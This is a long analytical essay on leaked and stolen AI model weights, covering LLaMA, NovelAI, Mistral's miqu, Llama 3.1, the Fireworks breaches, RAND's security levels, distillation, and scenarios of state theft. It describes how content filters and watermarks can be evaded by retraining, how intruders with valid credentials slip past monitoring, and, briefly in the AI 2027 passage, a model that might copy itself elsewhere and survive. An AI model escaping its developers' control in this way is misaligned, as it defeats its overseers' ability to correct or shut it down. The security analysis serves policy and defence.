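Alpaca co-author Tatsunori Hashimoto credited much of its performance to LLaMA and called the original model "still a key bottleneck", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). A leak gives away the expensive part, and anyone who has the weights can adapt the model cheaply.

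The Alpaca and Vicuna teams may not have needed the leak. University researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, and the Alpaca team at Stanford asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights of its own. The two models are therefore better evidence of how easily people can modify a model once they have it than of the leak's effects.

### The demo that Stanford withdrew

Alpaca also shows how withdrawing access to a hosted model differs from recovering weights. The Stanford team's online demo had a filter for harmful content and a watermark (a statistical pattern that helps others recognise text from a model). On March 21, eight days after the launch, the team took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

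The shutdown worked immediately, because everyone who used the demo went through Stanford's service and the team had not released Alpaca's weights. But the training data and instructions were already public. By early April more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the code, according to The Stanford Daily, and a spin-off called Alpaca-LoRA had a live demo on Hugging Face. Taori and colleagues had written at the launch that people could get around the filter and the watermark by training their own models.

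Vicuna's online demo also had an outside filter, which checked what users typed, but the downloadable weights did not include it.

Meta could not make people with leaked copies install a repair. Some improvements did reach these users, but only because the users wanted them. On March 7, for instance, Presser pointed users to better code for choosing each next word, because Meta's default settings had been producing poor text. People readily install changes that make a model more useful, but they are less willing to install ones that make it refuse more requests, especially if they intend to misuse it.

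### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On June 6, 2023, the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

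As an example of what they feared, they reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix faults. But they thought that, at least for the time being, companies could update and control "centralized AI models" more effectively when people abused them, which is close to the case for exclusive custody.

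The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the model spreading, and how it had tracked LLaMA's use since the leak. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on Meta's own machines. Either arrangement would have kept the files at Meta, but would have been more limiting for researchers who needed to examine or retrain the weights. The senators wanted answers by June 15.

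On July 18, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with Microsoft, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It did so on looser terms than the first LLaMA. The licence allowed many commercial uses, and people outside research could get the files. Meta had therefore chosen to give up the ability to recall its model, which it had lost by accident with the first LLaMA in March.

Llama 2 included chat models that Meta had trained for safety as well as helpfulness. In a sense, these were a repaired version of LLaMA. Many people had good reason to switch because the new models were better, but anyone who preferred the original could keep using it.

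### How well does LLaMA test the argument?

Meta couldn't recall LLaMA, even though it knew about the leak almost at once, had lawyers and money, and got quick cooperation from the sites it contacted. A smaller developer would probably have done no better.

The case is much less useful as a test of whether one leak can defeat many safeguards at once, because LLaMA had so few. Meta did not offer the model as a hosted service, so Meta had no user accounts to ban, no prompts to monitor and no filter between the model and the public. The model also had little training in refusing requests, as the senators' example suggests. The leak in March defeated the approval process, the licence and Meta's ability to decide who got the next copy. A company that lost the weights of a heavily guarded commercial model would lose far more safeguards than Meta did.

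Meta had also given up exclusive custody before the leak, and secrecy then depended on every approved recipient. If each of 1,000 recipients had independently had only a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would have been:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Those numbers are invented, but they show why careful vetting may not be enough when many people have copies. They also show why the LLaMA leak shouldn't be used to estimate how likely thieves are to steal weights from a company that shares them with nobody. That depends on the company's own security, which the leak barely tested.

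### Predicted and documented harm

Many people expected misuse. Willison listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and radicalisation, and said he worried a lot about radicalisation. CyberScoop described spam and disinformation as easy uses, but said most harmful adaptations would take real technical skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that because nobody fully knew what these models could do, every widely distributed one gave people another chance to find a dangerous ability.

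The early examples of misuse were fairly minor. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a Discord chatbot, which users prompted into hate speech. But according to the article *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so this misuse may not have resulted from the leak. The senators mentioned people using LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also cited the withdrawal of Alpaca's demo, which they blamed on incorrect and troubling answers, although the Stanford team had given costs and weak filters as its reasons.

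In 2024, news reports described a more serious case, in which researchers at China's top military academy had used a Llama model to build a military tool. Meta called the use unauthorised because its licence prohibited military applications. Meta was publishing its models openly by then, so the case is evidence that a licence can't control what people do with weights, but it doesn't show that the 2023 leak caused harm.

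Presser had predicted that LLaMA would not cause widespread harm. He compared it to the 1.5-billion-weight model that people had called dangerous in 2019 and that hardly anyone cared about four years later. So far his forecast looks better than the more alarming ones, partly because of LLaMA's limits. Presser was unimpressed that one of the larger versions didn't seem able to identify Captain Picard from *Star Trek*.

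But the small number of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer has no logs from private copies, and it's usually impossible to tell from a scam email which model wrote it. A disaster that depended on LLaMA would probably have come to light by now, but a modest increase in fraud or spam could easily have gone unnoticed.

Even a complete count of misuse would not settle how much harm the leak caused, because some of that harm would have happened anyway. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond existing tools. Assessing it means asking, for each kind of harm, what a wrongdoer could do without the model and how well existing defences would cope.

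This reasoning makes LLaMA look less alarming in the senators' example. A fraudster can write a note asking for money without AI, and families and banks can use the same defences whether a person or an AI wrote it. LLaMA may have made such notes easier to produce in large numbers, but showing that it added much harm would require evidence that writing them had been the fraudster's main difficulty. In many scams, finding victims and collecting the money are probably harder.

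CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then publicly available to download, so the leak gave people a more capable model to run without supervision. It added less capability for people who could already use ChatGPT, which the senators said criminals had used for phishing and malware, but it let them run a model without the risk of being banned.

The LLaMA leak added little risk beyond that of tools already available, which is a good reason not to treat it as a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, the theft or leak of a model with a dangerous ability that no available tool had would be much more serious.

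### Did the leak help research?

Supporters of open models saw the leak as partly good news. Willison thought the technology was "clearly too important to be entirely controlled by a small group of companies". Guzman reported that some people hoped wider access would push developers to build better safeguards. *Runaway LLaMA* argued that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done far more good than harm up to that point.

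The speed of the work that followed supports this view. Within a month of the announcement, people had made LLaMA run on ordinary computers and shown that a university could build a passable chatbot for less than $600. Academics had previously struggled to study such models because companies kept the weights of the best ones private.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the leak rather than from Meta's original decision to share the model. Researchers who qualified for access could have done much of the same work without the leak. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

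That is probably too harsh, because it leaves out the hobbyists and independent programmers who didn't fit Meta's categories and meant no harm. They are the people the leak most plausibly helped, and some of them were good at making models run on cheap hardware. Their head start ended four and a half months after the torrent, when Llama 2 came out and they could legally download a better model. Unless the leak helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2 openly, most of its effects, good and bad, were limited to those months.

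## What do other leaked models add?

LLaMA leaked from an approved recipient, and Meta had few safeguards on it to lose. Four other cases add some of the missing evidence. Hackers took an image model from the company behind NovelAI in 2022, a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 apparently leaked a day before its planned release. In October 2026, intruders at the hosting company Fireworks AI reached some customers' "incomplete" weights. None of these developers is known to have recovered every copy. None of the cases involved a leading closed model, so they reveal little about how often thieves succeed against the best-defended companies.

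### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI, a subscription service run by Anlatan, generates stories and anime-style pictures. Its image model was a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, but Anlatan kept its own version private. In October 2022 someone broke into the company's systems and took the weights, which then spread online.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the theft of a hosted commercial model. Only Anlatan held the weights, and customers had to log in and pay. The leak also included software. In a copyright takedown notice published by GitHub, Anlatan complained that one user's repositories linked to downloads of its leaked software and contained its "backend infrastructure", the code behind its service. Someone who has only a weights file must find or write the software to run it, so taking both saves a good deal of work.

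In the same notice, Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the user distributing "our model and development code". GitHub could take down the user's pages but not files stored elsewhere, so Anlatan had to approach each host separately. A Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes Anlatan's complaint to Google about leaked checkpoints, which lists a Google Drive link. In *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, another Hugging Face user, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, gave November 12, 2022 as the date of a complaint from Anlatan to Google, so the company was still trying to remove copies a month after the break-in.

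The first thread also accuses the publisher of Anything V3, another anime image model, of building it from the stolen weights. The accusation comes from users who were campaigning against Anything V3, and it is unproven. It is technically plausible, though, because people can merge two models that share an ancestor by averaging their weights. If a particular weight is *a* in one model and *b* in the other, the merged model might use:

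0.7 × *a* + 0.3 × *b*

Doing this for every weight takes minutes and needs no training. The resulting file matches neither original, so a website that searches for exact copies of the stolen file won't find it. A developer trying to recall a stolen model may therefore also have to look for models made from it.

Anlatan called the leak software piracy, which seems a fair description. The theft was serious for the company because people got a paid product for free. It probably added little danger for anyone else, since people could already make pictures with Stable Diffusion.

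### Mistral's "miqu"

In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face without explanation, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan. Its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company often released models with little announcement.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. He called the model an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few chosen customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace where a copy came from.

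It was also already quantised, so people could skip the compression work that had followed the LLaMA leak.

Mistral's reaction was much milder than Meta's or Anlatan's. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the person who had posted the files "might consider attribution". This made sense if Mistral thought a recall was hopeless. The company also had less to protect than Anlatan did, because the model was old and derived from Llama 2, which was already public.

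Still, the leak gave the public a better model than Mistral had published. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users, miqu did at least as well as Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only through its own service, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. Enthusiasts ran these tests in a hurry, but the results suggest that an old model can still be valuable to people outside the company. A developer may guard its older checkpoints less carefully than its newest ones, even though an older model may still be better than anything the public has.

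### Llama 3.1, a day early

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, on July 23, 2024, as planned. The day before, someone allegedly posted the model on Hugging Face, and people offered it for download on 4chan, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. It is unclear who posted it or how they obtained it. Trying to recover the leaked copies was pointless once Meta had released the model.

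A day's head start gave very little advantage. The full model had 405 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take 18 hours, and by then the official version would have been nearly ready. Running it at full size would require at least eleven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The leak took away Meta's last chance to withhold Llama 3.1 completely. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before launch in 2026 because nobody outside the company had the weights. If Meta had found a dangerous fault in Llama 3.1 the evening before release, cancelling would have kept the model from most people, but not from those who had already downloaded it. Just before an open release, testing is nearly finished and the weights are often spread across more machines and partners, so leaks may be common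 then.

Llama 3.1 was also by far the most capable of the models in these cases relative to its time. At its release, it ranked second of the 67 models tracked by the research group Epoch AI, according to the group's *Llama 3.1-405B*. It scored 128 on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results, against 130 for the best closed model in the comparison. By late 2026 it had fallen to 169th of 248, and the top score was 173. The danger a leaked model adds can shrink quickly as better models become available, even though the leaked copy works as well as before.

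### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, runs models for other companies and lets them train customised versions. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or the traffic between users and models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

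That changed a month later, on November 9, when Fireworks published an update based on an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The company said the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are passwords and similar codes that give programs access to other systems. David's summary of the same update refers to "incomplete model weights".

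The word "incomplete" could mean two different things, and two Chinese-language reports translate it differently. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, used a word meaning "not whole", which suggests missing pieces. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, used a word meaning "unfinished", which suggests checkpoints from training runs still in progress. The difference matters greatly to the model's owner, because a file with large pieces missing may be useless, while a checkpoint saved near the end of training usually runs and may be almost as good as the final version.

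The word "access" is also ambiguous, because an intruder can open a folder without copying its contents. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the cybercriminals stole billing information and "AI-specific data", but did not mention weights. The safest reading is that intruders reached some customers' incomplete weights and may have taken them.

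A second breach began on October 23, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder used that provider to get into the machines and run a program, exposing more customer data. Fireworks would have been vulnerable to this attack even if its own network had been perfectly secure.

The intruders behind the early October breach probably weren't looking for weights. Fireworks linked it to a financially motivated group involved in LLMjacking, which means stealing access to AI models and reselling it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig cited researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Once a host like Fireworks finds a stolen password, it can cancel it and end the buyer's access, but it can't cut off access to a copied weights file.

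Fireworks replaced credentials, closed off network routes, isolated affected systems and suspended customers' ability to upload and download some datasets. According to 杨, the company saw no further successful intrusions into its customer-facing systems after October 25. These measures protect data still on Fireworks' machines but don't affect copies elsewhere. The software company Notion, one of the customers, faced the same limit with its chat transcripts. On November 4 it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Four days later it received the dataset the intruders had reached and found real customers' conversations in it.

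Fireworks' customers had what this argument calls exclusive custody, at least if Fireworks would take a model offline when asked. That didn't help them, because being able to give a host instructions doesn't mean being able to secure its systems. Sharing a host also exposes different developers to the same failure. Two companies could train different models, write different filters and never exchange a file, yet lose both models to one stolen password at their host.

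### Has anyone confirmed a theft of weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case. Someone broke into NovelAI, which kept its model private, the weights spread, and the company acknowledged this in its copyright notices.

The statement makes more sense in context. The report is about general-purpose AI, and the passage concerns closed models that are very expensive to develop, which excludes an anime image model. The passage also distinguishes theft from leakage, and people with permission to hold the files appear to have leaked LLaMA and miqu. Llama 3.1 could have been stolen or leaked, but Meta was about to give the model away. All of these cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed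 the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

The Fireworks breach probably doesn't overturn that version either. The intruders may not have copied the weights, which were incomplete and belonged to customers of a company that mostly runs open models. But the breach does make the original statement less reassuring. By November 2026 Fireworks, a major AI hosting company, had admitted that intruders reached customers' weights, a month after saying it had no evidence of this.

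Three other incidents from 2026 could easily be mistaken for thefts of weights:

- In April, Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had got into its Mythos preview through a contractor's systems. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). There was no report that it had taken the weights.
- Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* describes how the company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, while one programmer used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages and keep it available.
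- In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT and Gemini on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

In the Mythos case, the outsiders had only hosted access, so Anthropic kept all its ways of correcting the model. The Claude Code leak was almost the reverse of a weights theft, since it exposed the software around the model but not the model itself. Anthropic could still decide who used Claude.

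Extraction is harder to classify. It usually means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, as the Stanford team did on a small scale when it used an OpenAI model to make Alpaca. The new model has some of the original's abilities, but usually not all of them. The original developer can stop further extraction by banning the accounts asking the questions, but it can't control a model that somebody has already trained. For correction, successful extraction is therefore like theft of part of the model's ability, except that it takes much longer than copying a file and the developer has a chance to catch it through monitoring.

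### How the four cases compare

| Case | Who held the weights | How they got out | Developer's response | The copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Anlatan | Break-in | Copyright notices to several hosts | Spread publicly |
| Miqu, 2024 | Mistral and a few customers | A customer's employee | Confirmed the leak and suggested attribution | Spread publicly |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Meta, about to publish | Unclear | Released the model the next day | Soon indistinguishable from legal copies |
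| Fireworks, 2026 | Fireworks, for its customers | Break-in at a host, if anyone copied them | Replaced credentials, isolated systems and warned customers | Unknown |

Partners played a part in at least two of these cases, and in LLaMA's, but they failed in different ways. A trusted employee of Mistral's customer passed on a file, which better network security might not have prevented. A developer could avoid this by letting customers use a hosted model without sending them the weights. Fireworks ran models for customers who needed a host, and its defences failed. Those customers could choose a more secure host or run the models themselves, though running them might be no safer if their own security is worse.

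Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made a similar point about the Mythos preview. Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies at that stage, but Lindner thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access, making a leak nearly inevitable. The number of people who can reach a model matters more than the number of organisations with access. Outsiders with only hosted access can leak their passwords, but they can't leak the model itself unless they have the weights.

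Anlatan, Mistral and Meta knew that their models had leaked, because strangers were posting links. If the Fireworks intruders kept any weights, there may be fewer copies to look for, but someone would first have to establish that those copies exist.

Of the five cases, only Anlatan's and Meta's with the first LLaMA were real attempts to recover a leaked model, and both failed. Mistral hardly tried, Meta no longer had any reason to with Llama 3.1, and it is unknown whether Fireworks' customers have anything to recover. Two failures are a small sample, but copying is so easy that a success would be much more surprising.

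### Why the record is so thin

Public leaks are almost certain to become known, because anyone can find a model posted on 4chan, but a theft may stay secret if the thief keeps quiet. The known cases therefore overrepresent people who wanted to share a model, compared with people who wanted to use or sell one privately.

The Fireworks breach shows how a victim can miss an intrusion. On October 7 an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company. Uber's alerts never fired, according to David, and Uber learned of the breach from its supplier two days later. A thief with a real password can look much like an ordinary employee to a monitoring system. Copying a weights file of several hundred gigabytes might be more noticeable than reading records, but companies routinely move such files.

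Even a company that notices a theft may keep it secret. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because breach laws cover the personal data its attacker had obtained, such as driver's licences, but model weights don't contain such records. KQED reported in 2026 that no mandatory public disclosure regime was in force for cases in which AI systems escape their developers' controls, and cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no such cases. A developer whose weights were stolen would also have reasons to stay silent, since announcing the theft could frighten investors and show other thieves what was possible.

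A little arithmetic shows how much to read into the silence. Suppose that a developer notices half of all quiet thefts and that the public hears about 30% of those. Each theft then has a 15% chance of becoming public. (Both figures are invented.) The chance that *n* independent thefts all stay out of the record is:

0.85ⁿ

If each theft independently had a 15% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public thefts would be 85% after one theft, 44% after five, and about 4% after twenty. On these assumptions, a clean record is decent evidence against twenty thefts but hardly any evidence against one or two, and a single theft would be enough to remove a developer's means of correcting that model. If the thief were an intelligence agency, the chance of the theft becoming public would probably be well below 15%, so a clean record would be even weaker evidence.

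## Could a state steal frontier weights, and what would a secret theft change?

A capable state could probably steal frontier weights if it made the theft a priority. Press accounts from December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third of five security levels, and stopping a state takes the fourth or fifth. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state took a leading model's weights, but a spy who succeeded would have strong reasons to hide it. After a secret theft, the developer keeps making decisions as if it still held every copy, which is worse than knowing about a leak. But a state that steals a valuable secret will usually try to keep it from others, so fewer people end up with the model than after a public leak.

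### RAND's five classes of attacker

The scale most people use for this problem comes from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

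| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
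| Leading institution, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| Top institution, top priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

A company at SL3 should be able to withstand a criminal gang but may still lose to an ordinary intelligence operation. The difference isn't only money. Nevo and colleagues judged that some of the 38 routes were probably open only to states. (Their summary says about a dozen and a later chapter says eight.)

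The operations in the fourth row are fairly routine. Nevo and colleagues write that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 of them a year. Suppose a company's defences would stop 98% of such operations, which is an invented and rather generous figure. If a state tried 20 times over several years, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

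Real attempts on one company wouldn't be independent, because defenders learn from the attacks they catch and attackers learn from the ones that fail. But a defence that seems very strong against one attempt can still be weak against an attacker who keeps trying.

The scale is less precise than it looks. The experts broadly agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do but disagreed much more about states, so the consensus behind SL4 and SL5 is the weakest. Nevo and colleagues also wrote that they didn't intend the levels as a standard, although people now cite them as ratings.

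The scale may also be out of date, since it measures attackers partly by how many people they have. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases in which hackers misused Claude models, and concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Anthropic sells these models, so it may overrate them a little. But if the report is even partly right, ten people in 2026 can do some of what took 100 people in 2024, and a defence designed to stop crime syndicates will stop fewer of them than it used to.

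In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought it wasn't yet feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the top class of attacker. They guessed that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. This is a problem for keeping a model correctable, because corrections depend on hosted access, which means keeping the weights on machines that serve the public. A model on a completely isolated network would be much safer from spies, but customers couldn't use it.

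### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

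Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact grade, because outsiders can't see most of a company's controls. It is a weaker objection to the main finding, because Anthropic had said much the same thing four months earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises an appendix on weight security. According to the post, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using novel chains of software flaws that nobody has had a chance to fix. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, met the higher standard of stopping those attackers too.

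The August admission is better evidence than an anonymous account of a grade, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Johnson (2026) reported in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* that Anthropic also raised hacking concerns in October, in the filing for its share sale. The filing adds only a little evidence, because companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in such documents.

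The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. In May 2025 Anthropic amended ASL-3 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats it must protect against. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under Anthropic's policy, employees count as sophisticated insiders if they have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3, which is roughly where the reviews reportedly placed Anthropic.

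Less is public about the other leading developers. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels as targets that rise with a model's abilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The targets reflect what Google thinks a future model would need, so outsiders can't use them to judge what security Google has achieved.

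EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the grades apply to companies, not to particular models. A company could guard one model better than another. The most tempting target may be a model that the public has never used. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model private removes the risk from outside users, but it doesn't isolate the weights if employees and their software agents need the model all day.

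Rosen thinks the companies should cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow their work on new models. The risk of delay probably explains much of the gap. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

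### What spies are known to have taken

The best-known cases of spying on AI companies involve designs and plans, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents in May 2022 and took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Ding was secretly working with Chinese technology companies at the time. Google did not find out for about a year and a half. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

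The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from an employee forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the public learned of the break-in more than a year later, and only because people talked to reporters.

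Neither case proves that a state could steal weights, which are much larger than documents. Nevo and colleagues expected the weights of frontier models to run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice. The Ding case does show how long an employee with legitimate access can keep copying secrets, even at a company with Google's resources.

State hackers have a more worrying record elsewhere. Nevo and colleagues list severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. They add that most advanced intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Readers can't check this claim, but it fits with how intelligence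 agencies work.

The companies seem to take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from US intelligence to deal with foreign spies. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, said that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

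### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, leaves the developer in a different position from weight theft because the weights are not taken, though people sometimes describe it as theft of a model. The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 was about this kind of copying, done through hosted access.

Anyone distilling a model needs accounts with its developer, who can monitor and count their queries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had those figures because every exchange passed through its own systems. A spy who copies the weights file may leave a trace during the transfer, but the developer has no record of how the copy is used afterwards.

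Stolen weights also include abilities that a distilled copy may lack. A distiller learns from the answers that reach customers after filtering, so an ability that the filters reliably block is hard to copy this way. Someone with the weights gets that ability too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. One of its defences is to show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. When Anthropic trained base models on transcripts made under these defences, the gains in coding and hacking fell clearly, but the results in biology were mixed. As of August, Anthropic used these defences only on Fable 5 and described their resistance to deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust".

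Success against distillation could make theft more likely, which Anthropic's August report gives as one reason protecting weights will get harder. As a developer checks its customers more carefully and limits what a distiller can learn, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. That isn't a good argument for tolerating distillation, which a developer can at least interrupt.

### Two imagined thefts

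Two published scenarios describe a state stealing the weights of a model more capable than anything the public has. They are stories, so they aren't evidence of how likely such a theft is, but they are useful here because their assumptions about what the victim can still do are fairly clear.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company keeps its best model, Agent-2, for internal use, partly because the model might be able to copy itself to other machines and survive there. In February 2027 China steals the weights. A monitoring system notices the suspicious transfer almost at once, OpenBrain tells the White House, and everyone involved is confident that a state was responsible. Although the scenario makes detection easy, the Americans still cannot switch off the stolen copy.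 They add military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team to prevent further thefts.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario with a more cautious developer. The developer plans to stop work on its new model for at least a few months because it doesn't have safeguards it trusts. If it can't find any, it intends to ask the government to prevent companies from building models above a certain capability. While it is still discussing these plans, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with help from an insider, and uses the model to build more powerful ones.

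A pause is another way to correct a model, and theft defeats it much as it defeats a shutdown, because the thief carries on after the developer stops. The timing is also particularly bad, because the safeguards the developer was waiting for don't exist yet for the thief to copy. Wasil and colleagues consider a foreign power that develops good safeguards itself. Those safeguards would help it keep control of the model, but it could still use the model to attack other countries.

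They conclude that the US government would have few options after such a theft, because nobody can "unrelease" weights, and that most of its preparation should go into prevention. They also remark that this kind of attack is easier to detect after it has happened, but that detecting it then is less useful. That is correct for getting the file back, but it understates how much else depends on the developer finding out.

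### When the developer doesn't know

A developer that discovers a theft within a day can still close the security hole, warn the people most likely to be attacked, rush out fixes for software flaws that the model could find, and reconsider whether to train the next model on the same machines. If it never finds out, it does none of this and keeps assuming that it has sole control of the weights.

Staged rollout depends on timing, so a secret theft would badly undermine it. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies urged organisations to move to newer encryption as soon as possible. Keeping the discoveries secret gives organisations time to make that move. If a state had secretly stolen a model capable of the same discoveries,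 it might already be reading messages that others planned to protect next year, and nobody would know that the move was more urgent. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

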